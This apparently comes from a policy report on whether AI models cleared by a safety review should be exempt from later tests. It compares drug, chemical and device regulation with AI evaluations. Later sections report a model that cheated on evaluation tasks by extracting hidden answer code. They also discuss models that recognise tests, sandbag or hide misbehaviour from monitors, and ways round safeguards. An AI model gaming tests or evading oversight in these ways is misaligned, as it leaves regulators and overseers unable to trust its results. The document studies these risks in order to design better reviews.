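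Nobody can work out from the weights of Cedar's program how it will read a particular scan, but testing can predict its behaviour statistically. This is possible because the program has one job, receives one kind of input and gives answers that doctors can compare with a diagnosis. The prediction holds for patients and scanners like those in the test.

A general-purpose AI model has the same opaque weights but none of these limits on its use. Reviewers cannot list everything that users will ask it to do, and its results depend on the tools and computing time it has. So a regulator can promise much less about Model A than the FDA can about a program for reading scans, and should grant a correspondingly smaller exemption.

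Some features of the older schemes would still work well. A developer and a regulator could agree in advance on routine changes to Model A, such as support for another language, and on tests that every new version must pass. The regulator could treat questions as resolved only if the March reviewers examined them. It could also keep the power to reopen those questions by order for public safety, without weighing the cost to the developer.

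The aviation committee's fixed point of comparison would also suit AI. Each new version of Model A would have to resemble the version that reviewers tested, even if it differed little from last month's version. Retrofitting a model can be easier than retrofitting an aircraft, because a developer that hosts its own model can repair every copy overnight. But if the developer has released the weights, it cannot recall or repair copies that others have downloaded.

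The NRC's 40-year certification term does not suit AI models. The agency lengthened its certifications because experience with new reactors accumulates slowly, but a popular AI model can get more use in a week than it got in months of testing. The same reasoning would favour early and frequent renewals for AI, since reviewers would have something new to learn each time.

The idea of an "affected area" is even harder to apply to AI models. The FAA can usually assume that new seats will not change how the wings work. But further training can alter any of a model's weights, and the same weights are used in many tasks, so nobody can reliably predict which behaviors will change. Training a model to write better software may also make it better at breaking into networks. If a law let the developer retest only the capability it meant to change, the test would miss that side effect.

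Reactors also have a second safeguard, the containment. An applicant can satisfy the aircraft-impact rule with a containment that stays intact even if the core does not stay cooled, so reviewers can be wrong about the core without causing a disaster. The nearest equivalents for an AI model are the filters and access controls around it, which should count in a review only while the developer alone holds the weights.

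## What was found when exempted products were examined later?

The FDA later reviewed medicines it had approved before 1962 and found that nearly a third failed a requirement that the original approvals had not covered. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examined far fewer of the industrial chemicals that a 1976 law left in use, so nobody knows how many would have failed. For medical devices, the evidence is mostly recalls, which are more common among devices cleared by comparison with a device that had been recalled.

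The medicines are the closest match to Model A, because the FDA had reviewed them before the new requirement existed. The chemicals are more like the hiring systems that the EU's Article 111 exempts, since no regulator had examined them first. The devices fall in between, because the FDA reviews each new one, but largely by comparing it with an older one.

### Medicines approved only for safety

From 1938 American companies had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962 Congress added that it must also be effective, and required the FDA to evaluate the medicines it had already approved on evidence of safety alone. Model A would be in the same position if section 10 gained a new test after the March review, because the regulator's evidence about it would come from a review that didn't include that test.

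Congress exempted some older medicines from the new requirement to prove effectiveness. In *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger* (1973), the Supreme Court held that this exemption covered only drugs that had never been subject to the rules for new drugs. A medicine that had once gone through the FDA's process therefore had to prove its effectiveness. Pre-clearance does the opposite by exempting a product because it was reviewed earlier.

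The FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to make the first evaluation, which began in April 1966, according to the Academy's *The Drug Efficacy Study*. Thirty panels, each responsible for a group of diseases, reviewed the claims made for 80 percent of the medicines Americans used. Mintz (1969) reported in *FDA and Panalba* that the panels concluded that manufacturers of a significant proportion of the products lacked substantial evidence for at least one claim.

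The FDA made the final decisions. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reprints the figures the agency gave Congress. The review covered about 3,400 products with more than 16,000 claimed uses. By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of them, or 65 percent of the products, effective for at least one use and about 1,050 ineffective. It was still considering 167.

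This is the clearest case of a re-examination that mostly confirmed earlier approvals, but the 65 percent figure is generous because a product passed if just one of its claimed uses was upheld, and the average product had nearly five. The review also covered only whether the medicines worked, so it did not retest the original safety findings.

If Congress had deemed every approved medicine to meet the 1962 requirement, exempting most of them would have done little harm, but about a thousand ineffective products would have stayed on sale with an official status implying that they worked. Legislators could not have identified the ineffective ones in 1962, because the earlier law had not required companies to prove effectiveness. There is no reason to expect the same proportion of failures among AI models, but some will probably fail a test for something that earlier reviewers never looked for.

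The review also affected products that the FDA had never approved, whose makers had relied on another maker's approval. The agency estimates that for every medicine with a safety approval, five identical, related or similar ones were on the market, which would be about 17,000 products. When the FDA found the original ineffective, the related products had to leave the market too. SB 1047 had no such rule for AI models exempted by comparison.

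### Fifty years to settle one case

The expert panels finished in about three years, but acting on their findings took decades. Before the FDA can take a drug off the market for lacking evidence of effectiveness, it must offer the company a hearing. Under the policy set out in FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the drug may stay on the market while the proceeding is open. A company therefore gains from delay even if it expects to lose.

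The FDA closed one of the last proceedings on 27 May 2026. It concerned Syntest, a tablet that combined estrogens with methyltestosterone to treat menopausal symptoms in women whom estrogen alone had not helped. The case file dates from 1976. Two companies had requested a hearing, according to Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years FDA Finalizes DESI Notice* (2026). FDA's *Drugs for Human Use; Drug Efficacy Study Implementation* states that the agency proposed its finding in April 2003 and made it final after the companies withdrew all outstanding requests. In August the FDA extended the decision's effective date for the second time, according to the title of ModernAction's *Drugs for Human Use; Drug Efficacy Study Implementation* (2026).

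Five proceedings remain open, including one on amphetamines and one on slow-release nitroglycerin. In 2016, when just under a dozen were open, the national drug directory had almost 250 entries for products with the ingredients they covered. Only about 50 of those entries were for FDA-approved products.

These are the slowest cases. The FDA had decided most of the others by 1984, but that was still 22 years after the law changed. Few AI models will stay in commercial use nearly that long. If Model A stayed exempt while its developer contested a reopening, a delay of two or three years could help the developer as much as winning would.

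### Chemicals that nobody had reviewed

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA before making or importing a new chemical. When the agency began reviewing those notices in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce, and the act let them stay on the market. The Government Accountability Office reported in 1994 that the official inventory had grown to about 72,000 substances. The EPA had reviewed the 10,000 added since 1979 as new chemicals.

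The EPA made very little progress with the original 62,000 chemicals. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that the agency had complete test data for six and had not finished assessing even those. By 2006 it had required tests on fewer than 200, or less than one in 300, according to GAO. It had banned or limited only five existing chemicals or classes of chemicals. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* cites the court reversal of the agency's 1989 asbestos rule as an example of how difficult such restrictions were to impose.

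The main obstacle was that the act let the EPA order a company to test a chemical only after the agency had shown, from information about risk or about production and exposure, that the chemical warranted testing. The missing information was often what a test would have supplied. The EPA instead set up a voluntary programme to obtain test data on about 2,800 chemicals that companies produced or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. For more than 200 high-volume chemicals, the industry did not agree to supply the data.

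So the short list of restrictions is poor evidence that the other chemicals were either safe or dangerous. The GAO noted in 1990 that the EPA had not produced a list of chemicals that needed no testing, so even the makers of harmless chemicals had no such list to show worried customers.

The EPA had at least reviewed the 10,000 newer chemicals, but the act did not require companies to test a chemical before submitting it, and they generally didn't. Instead, the EPA predicted toxicity by comparing each new chemical with others of similar molecular structure. In 2005 GAO concluded that these reviews gave only limited assurance that the EPA would identify risks before a chemical went on sale.

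Congress rewrote much of the act in 2016. The EPA must now evaluate existing chemicals in order of priority and by set deadlines, and it can order tests without first showing that a chemical may be harmful. It found an unreasonable risk in each of the first ten chemicals it evaluated, including asbestos. The agency chose those ten from a list of chemicals it was already worried about, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Still, it suggests that some seriously hazardous chemicals stayed in use for forty years because the earlier law made it hard to act on them.

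An AI law could easily repeat the mistake of the old testing condition. Suppose the regulator had to show that Model A was dangerous before it could reopen the model's clearance, but had to reopen the clearance before it could require access for tests. The exemption would then last until an outsider happened to find the evidence.

### Devices cleared by comparison

Nearly all medical devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. A predicate may be a device that had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious category, for products with a high probability of causing serious harm or death.

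*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, examined what happens when manufacturers rely on such predicates. It covered the 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those devices (44 percent) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall.

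Manufacturers had used 104 of the 156 devices as predicates for 265 newer ones, which the researchers compared with matched controls. Devices that relied on a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as the controls to have such a recall themselves (95 percent confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

Even the bottom of that range is a large effect, but copying a faulty design is only one possible cause. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, and an application for a new heart pump will normally cite an older one. Matching should remove some of this difference, though probably not all of it. A recall can also concern one badly made batch, so a successor might not share the fault.

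The study is most relevant to rules that give a new AI model credit for resembling an older one, such as the "no material difference" clause in Illinois's SB 3444. It is less relevant to the Model A clause, which exempts the same model the reviewers saw. A legislature that allows such comparisons could at least stop developers from citing a model whose own clearance has been reopened.

Some chains of comparison lead back to a product that nobody reviewed. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of the meshes that surgeons implant to support weak tissue, and found 11 with more than 100 descendants each. Two of the 11, including Mersilene Mesh with 183 descendants, were on sale before device regulation began in 1976. For six others, the FDA's database lacks the summary that the law requires. The summaries for the other three mention laboratory tests without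 giving the results. The FDA's website has no clinical data for any of the 11, although the agency may hold unpublished data.

A second *JAMA* study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023), analysed devices cleared between 2003 and 2018 and had more mixed results. New devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81 percent more likely than average to be recalled, MedTech Dive reports. But devices that cited older predicates had fewer recalls. Perhaps years of use give a product's faults time to appear. If so, a long record of trouble-free use is some evidence of safety, but a newly released AI model has no such record.

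### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The newest study of this kind covers 903 devices with AI software that the FDA authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of them, or 4.8 percent, had been recalled. They also checked whether the public record showed a clinical performance study for each device.

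| Clinical study in the public record | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

On these raw figures, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one. Most of the gap disappears after accounting for other differences between the devices. Software built into a physical device had a recall rate of 12.1 percent, against 2.1 percent for standalone software, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. For a typical device with no reported problems, the researchers estimated a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one. The uncertainty ranges, 1.6 to 16.8 percent and 1.2 to 12.7 percent, largely overlap.

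So the study only weakly supports the value of clinical evidence, and is more informative about what goes wrong. The problems reported most often among the recalled devices were in how people used them. Ren and colleagues suggest these problems may arise when a hospital uses a device in conditions unlike those it was developed for. A second review of the same device under the original conditions could easily miss them.

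Half of the recalls came within 15 months of authorisation. That figure probably understates how long faults take to appear, since many of the devices were new and their later recalls had not happened yet. The data also end before the FDA finalised its guidance on change control plans, so they are of little use for judging devices that companies retrain under such a plan.

An earlier study, Lee, Kramer and colleagues' *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), instead counted every recall of every device as a separate event. It found 182 recalls of 60 devices, and 43 percent of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Lee and colleagues suggest clearances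 that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. An AI developer could be asked for confirming data too, and could usually produce it much faster than a company that has to wait for data from patients.

### Why recall rates can mislead

Recall rates don't measure the quality of a review. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) examined 28,556 devices. Those that went through premarket approval, the stricter route, which requires clinical trials, had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of devices cleared by comparison with one already on the market, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. The difference arises because the FDA reserves premarket approval for the riskiest products, such as implants that keep people alive, and a small fault in one of those is enough to prompt a recall.

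The same problem affects any comparison between exempt and reviewed AI models. A sensible legislature would exempt the models that looked safest, so the exempt models might have fewer incidents than the rest even if the exemption did some harm.

Reports of harm are also hard to trace to a cause. In 2021 a unit of Johnson & Johnson added machine learning to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Between the change and late 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured. Reuters notes that the reports are unconfirmed and not meant to establish causes. The system's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. Nobody can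 tell whether problems became more frequent without knowing how many operations used TruDi in each period.

Even a demanding first review reveals little about which products will fail. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a study of 193 high-risk devices approved between 2014 and 2023. Most features of the devices, their main trials and their regulatory history had no significant association with later recalls. A developer could cite this as evidence that repeating a review wastes money, but it is also a reason not to rely on the first review for long. Both points favour monitoring products in use, which pre-clearance need not prevent.

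A lack of recalls can mean that nobody has looked for problems. By December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled devices. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Most of the others may be good, but the recall record cannot confirm this.

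Harmless exemptions are underrepresented in the evidence for a similar reason. Researchers have studied exempted power plants, pelvic and hernia meshes and asbestos at length because people suspected harm. They have little reason to study a harmless chemical on the 1979 inventory.

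## How long does a safety evaluation of an AI model stay valid?

There is no standard period, because some findings about an unchanged model last much longer than others. If testers show in March that a model can break into a certain kind of network, that remains true of those weights. If the testers try and fail, someone else may still succeed in November with better prompts, better tools or more computing time. Clearances mostly rest on failed attempts like these, which are the findings most likely to change.

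According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current methods give unreliable assessments of what models can do and how they tend to behave. Benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and no test before release can anticipate every way a model might fail. But some old results hold up well when testers repeat them with better methods, and a regulator would want to know which results those are.

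### Two scores on the same day

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7 percent under one test setup and 99.9 percent under another on the same day in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the model's efficiency with that of people, who can solve every game.

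The two setups use different harnesses, the software that shows the model each position and passes its moves back to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's models alike and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When a game gets long, it condenses the earlier record instead of losing it, a process called compaction.

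| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter, Astra still beat its best Standard result by 34 points. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100.

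Astra did not change between the two runs, so the gap shows how much the score depends on the method. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch story did the same. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 percent and Astra's 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

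OpenAI had already looked into Sol's low score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a similar effect.

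A safety review can go wrong in the same way, with more serious consequences than in these games. Suppose the March reviewers test Model A's hacking skills in a harness that doesn't keep a record of what the model has tried, while customers use one that does. The result underestimates the model's skills from the first day. If the developer instead adds this memory for customers only in June, the result is accurate in March but out of date three months later, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

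A plain, uniform harness is a good way to rank companies' models, but a safety reviewer should use the strongest setup that a determined user could plausibly build, which may include tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could execute its own code, and Astra wrote maze solvers, search programs and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares three harnesses across five models on a test for AI assistants, makes the general point that published scores mix what a model can do with what the harness lets it do.

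### Eleven hours or more than 270

A result can also depend on how the testers score it afterwards. METR, the evaluation organisation, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it would complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

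Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same kind of harness (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores such attempts.

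| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

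No way of scoring a model that finds the hidden answer is clearly right. The model has not shown that it can do the work, but it has shown some skill at getting round controls, which also matters to a safety reviewer. A regulator who received only the figure of 11.3 hours would miss this.

METR has made errors in both directions. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake in its statistical model that had made the fitted curves too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent, without anyone rerunning the models.

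Other defensible choices would have changed the estimates more. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours using all of METR's tasks, but about 7 hours using only its unpublished tasks. When METR recalculated the result as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this assumed better performance. This is because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which can raise estimates at the upper end. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters most, often changing estimates by a factor of two in either direction.

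An agency that cleared Model A because its time horizon was measured at 10 hours might later learn that the figure should have been 8 or 20. The agency should keep the full logs as well as the figure, so that it can rescore the old runs when the method improves.

### Older models tested again

METR (2026) made new estimates for 14 models in January 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170 and about twice as many long tasks. The table gives some of the results.

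| Model | Earlier estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |

METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance, so they are not evidence that GPT-5 became more capable after its release. Most of the new estimates also fell inside the old confidence intervals. The old interval for GPT-5 was 68 to 281 minutes, so a regulator who had recorded the whole interval would already have allowed for the new estimate of 214 minutes.

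METR did not repeat the tests on 19 other models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A regulator that wanted to recheck a cleared model would need the developer to keep a working copy of it.

A study by AISI, the UK government's testing body, separates the effect of better methods more cleanly, because it kept the tasks the same and changed how much computing the models could use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, and compared their scores at a typical published token budget with their scores at a much larger one.

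| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

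The gains in the first two rows varied a lot between models. The small gains on the software benchmarks are less informative than they look, since testers already used large budgets on them. The medical result is more striking, because a budget more than 600 times as large added almost nothing.

Models also did better when they could submit several answers, especially if they were told whether each one was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with that feedback and 9 points without it. Someone attacking a computer usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, so a test that allows one try with no feedback could understate the danger of misuse.

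The study also has good evidence that some results last. In mathematics, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most newer models. On the 32-step network attack that AISI also gave Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before the 100-million-token limit, apparently because it lacked the ability to get further. But on a set of shorter hacking puzzles, all ten models tested, including o3 from April 2025, were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

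Fixed weights do not acquire skills on their own, and better methods can bring out only what the model, its tools and its instructions can do together. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also supports this. It used older results from a public leaderboard to estimate upper limits on the accuracy open models could reach, and these limits mostly held for models tested later. The main exception was a set of hard mathematics problems. This evidence covers groups of models on standard benchmarks, so it gives only general support to a claim about Model A.

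Reviewers can partly predict how well a result will last by testing the model with several amounts of computing. If the score levels off well before the largest amount tested, more computing alone is unlikely to change the finding. If the score is still rising at that point, the result shows only the minimum the model can do.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. A model with this ability may behave differently during a test, which can bias the result in either direction. It may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. It may also deliberately underperform to hide a skill, or use its knowledge of how tests work to score higher.

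*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. For a randomly chosen test record and real record, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test record as more test-like about 89 percent of the time. The weakest model would do so 76 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

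Those models were answering a direct question, so the study does not show how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or whether it then acts differently. Some models do raise the subject themselves. Li and colleagues recount that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognise a test, since a model can do so without mentioning it.

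According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model said too often that it thought it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. For example, noticing the format of a test is different from changing behaviour because of it.

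deVadoss, whose configuration digests appeared earlier, gives a formula for the possible damage. Suppose a system misbehaves in a share p of real tasks. It recognises a share d of the test tasks, and on those it avoids a share e of its usual misbehaviour. The reviewers will then see it misbehave in only p(1 − de) of the test tasks.

In an invented example, a system misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks, and a review allows at most 5 failures in 100 test tasks. If the system cannot recognise the test, it passes about 6 percent of the time. If it recognises 80 percent of the test tasks and avoids three-quarters of its usual misbehaviour on those, its apparent failure rate drops to 4 percent, and it passes about 79 percent of the time. A larger test of the same kind would not help, because it would give a more precise estimate of the 4 percent rate rather than the 10 percent rate in real tasks.

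If the model's weights have not changed, the error was in the original finding and may be discovered only when someone builds a more realistic test. A regulator who repeated the original test every year could get the same reassuring result each time. It would be better to use several tests that differ in format and come from different organisations.

deVadoss proposes drawing the test from real use. The auditor secretly chooses in advance which of the system's ordinary tasks to check, commits to that choice in sealed form, and examines the outcomes afterwards. The system cannot tell which tasks count, so it has no way to behave better on them. This would suit frequent, minor failures, such as bad advice to customers. It is no use for finding out whether a model would help with a biological weapon, since nobody wants to discover that from a real case.

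A clean result can also be misleading. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was overt, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A regulator that cleared models mainly for producing no alarming incidents would reward concealment as well as good behaviour.

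### Safeguards after release

Some clearances would depend on a model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests and the filters around it. There is little evidence on how long these safeguards last, and nobody appears to have published a study that follows one model's safeguards from release onwards.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers a partial substitute, because it includes earlier releases. Its testers looked for "universal" ways round a model's safeguards, meaning methods that worked more than 75 percent of the time in at least one area of misuse. They found none for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They found some for other developers' models, so a rule that treated all safeguards as equally durable would be a mistake.

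The result for the two older models is encouraging, but it shows only that one group of testers did not succeed. In the models with weaknesses, expert-guided searches found roughly ten times as many universal methods as random searches did. A developer that hosts its own model may also have improved the filters since release. If so, a later test would provide little evidence about the safeguards the original reviewers saw.

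It is harder to say how long a safety evaluation stays valid when a model's weights are openly released. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) studies defences meant to survive further training by someone who wants to remove them, and sorts fifteen of them into types. The defence is fixed at release, but an attacker chooses afterwards how long to train, so a defence that held in a short test may fail under longer training. If an open model is safe only because it refuses dangerous requests, its safety evaluation should count for little in a clearance decision. A finding that the model lacks the dangerous skill should count for more, although further training could add some skills.

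### New users and new threats

A safety finding can also become outdated because different people start using the model. deVadoss describes the safety of a system in use as a failure rate for a stated mix of tasks. Suppose Model A gives a harmful answer to 1 percent of office questions and 10 percent of medical ones. If a tenth of its questions are medical, its overall failure rate is 1.9 percent. If a chain of clinics then signs up and half the questions become medical, the rate rises to 5.5 percent, even though the weights, prompts and filters are unchanged.

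The overall failure rate can change by at most the share of questions that shifts from one use to another, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates for those uses. Here 40 percent of the questions shift and the gap is 9 points, which gives the full rise of 3.6 points. A regulator that could tolerate a rise of 1 point would want the developer to notify it once about 11 percent of the questions had shifted. This works only if the reviewers measured the failure rate for each use separately, which they can't do for a use that nobody has thought of yet.

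The dangers that reviewers consider also change. METR mainly tested what Sol can do rather than how it tends to behave, because METR thinks capability matters more for the risk of losing control of current models. It expects behaviour to matter more as models improve. That was a sensible use of limited time in June 2026, but a later regulator could not treat the review as settling questions that METR had set aside.

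### The margin below a threshold

A safety finding usually lasts longer if the model was far below the level that would cause concern. Suppose section 10 limits the length of hacking task that a model may complete half the time, and that better prompts and tools increase the length Model A can manage by 50 percent a year, with no change to its weights. If the limit is M times the length measured in March, and the true length in March was k times the measured one, Model A reaches the limit log(M/k) / log(1.5) years after March.

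| The limit is | If the March result was accurate | If the true value was 55% higher | If the true value was twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the result | 5 months | Already over the limit | Already over the limit |
| 2 times the result | 21 months | 8 months | Already at the limit |
| 10 times the result | 5.7 years | 4.6 years | 4 years |

The growth rate is invented. The 55 percent is the size of METR's revision for GPT-5, and the factor of two is the uncertainty METR often finds from the choice of tasks. With a narrow margin, the accuracy of the first test matters more than the date of the next one, because an ordinary measurement error can mean the model is already over the limit on the first day. With a tenfold margin, even a large error leaves several years.

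The trend in new models does not apply to this calculation, because it comes from developers releasing new weights, and Model A's weights stay the same. METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a tenfold margin would disappear in about ten months, so a clearance based on that trend would be far too short for a fixed model.

Real improvements in method also come in jumps, so even a well-chosen average can mislead. OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games in a single retest. If the length of hacking task a model can complete jumped by that much, it would use up a twofold margin at once, but a tenfold margin would still have most of its years left if growth then slowed.

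Some developers retest on a schedule without saying how large a safety margin they keep. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that G42 plans to report on its most advanced models at least every six months. The review gives G42 no credit for considering later improvements to a model, because G42's framework neither mentions them nor adds a safety margin for them. A six-month interval would be too long for the top row of the table and shorter than necessary for the bottom row.

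*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask a developer to justify how long it proposes its safety case should stay valid, and to state what behaviour would invalidate its argument. The case under review was that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme against its developers. The reviewers objected that developers are trying to build some of those abilities because they make products more useful. This is a strong reason not to extend the finding to the next model, but a weaker reason to doubt it for the model the developer tested.

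*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a claim about a company's coding agent is valid for three months. The company must rerun the tests whenever it changes the model version, the harness or the agent's permissions. Until the agent passes, it can suggest changes to the company's code but cannot merge them. These rules deal well with the company's own changes, but they would not by themselves trigger a retest if someone outside the company discovered a new technique in week two.

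Evaluators can sometimes judge a model safe from a poor measurement if its capabilities are far enough below the danger threshold. METR's highest estimate for Sol was about 24 times its lowest, but METR still judged that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The conclusion is reasonable, but less independent than one based on a direct measurement.

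A model can be far below the threshold for one risk and at or above it for another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but places it below High in self-improvement. Any claim that Sol is safe to release therefore depends on its safeguards in the first two areas, and a reviewer should recheck those safeguards whenever someone finds a new way around them. The self-improvement finding could reasonably stand for longer.

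## Do the benefits of sparing cleared systems new evaluations outweigh the costs?

The benefits usually don't outweigh the costs if the cleared system would get no new evaluation. A short retest costs much less than a full review and can catch many of the same problems, so most arguments for exempting Model A better support testing it more cheaply or under clearer rules. Skipping the evaluation makes sense mainly when it would exactly repeat an old one or when the model is very unlikely to do serious harm.

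### The suspension of Fable 5

Developers want to know that a model they have released will stay released, but in June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5. Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI and several private organisations had helped to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, for thousands of hours in total.

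Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

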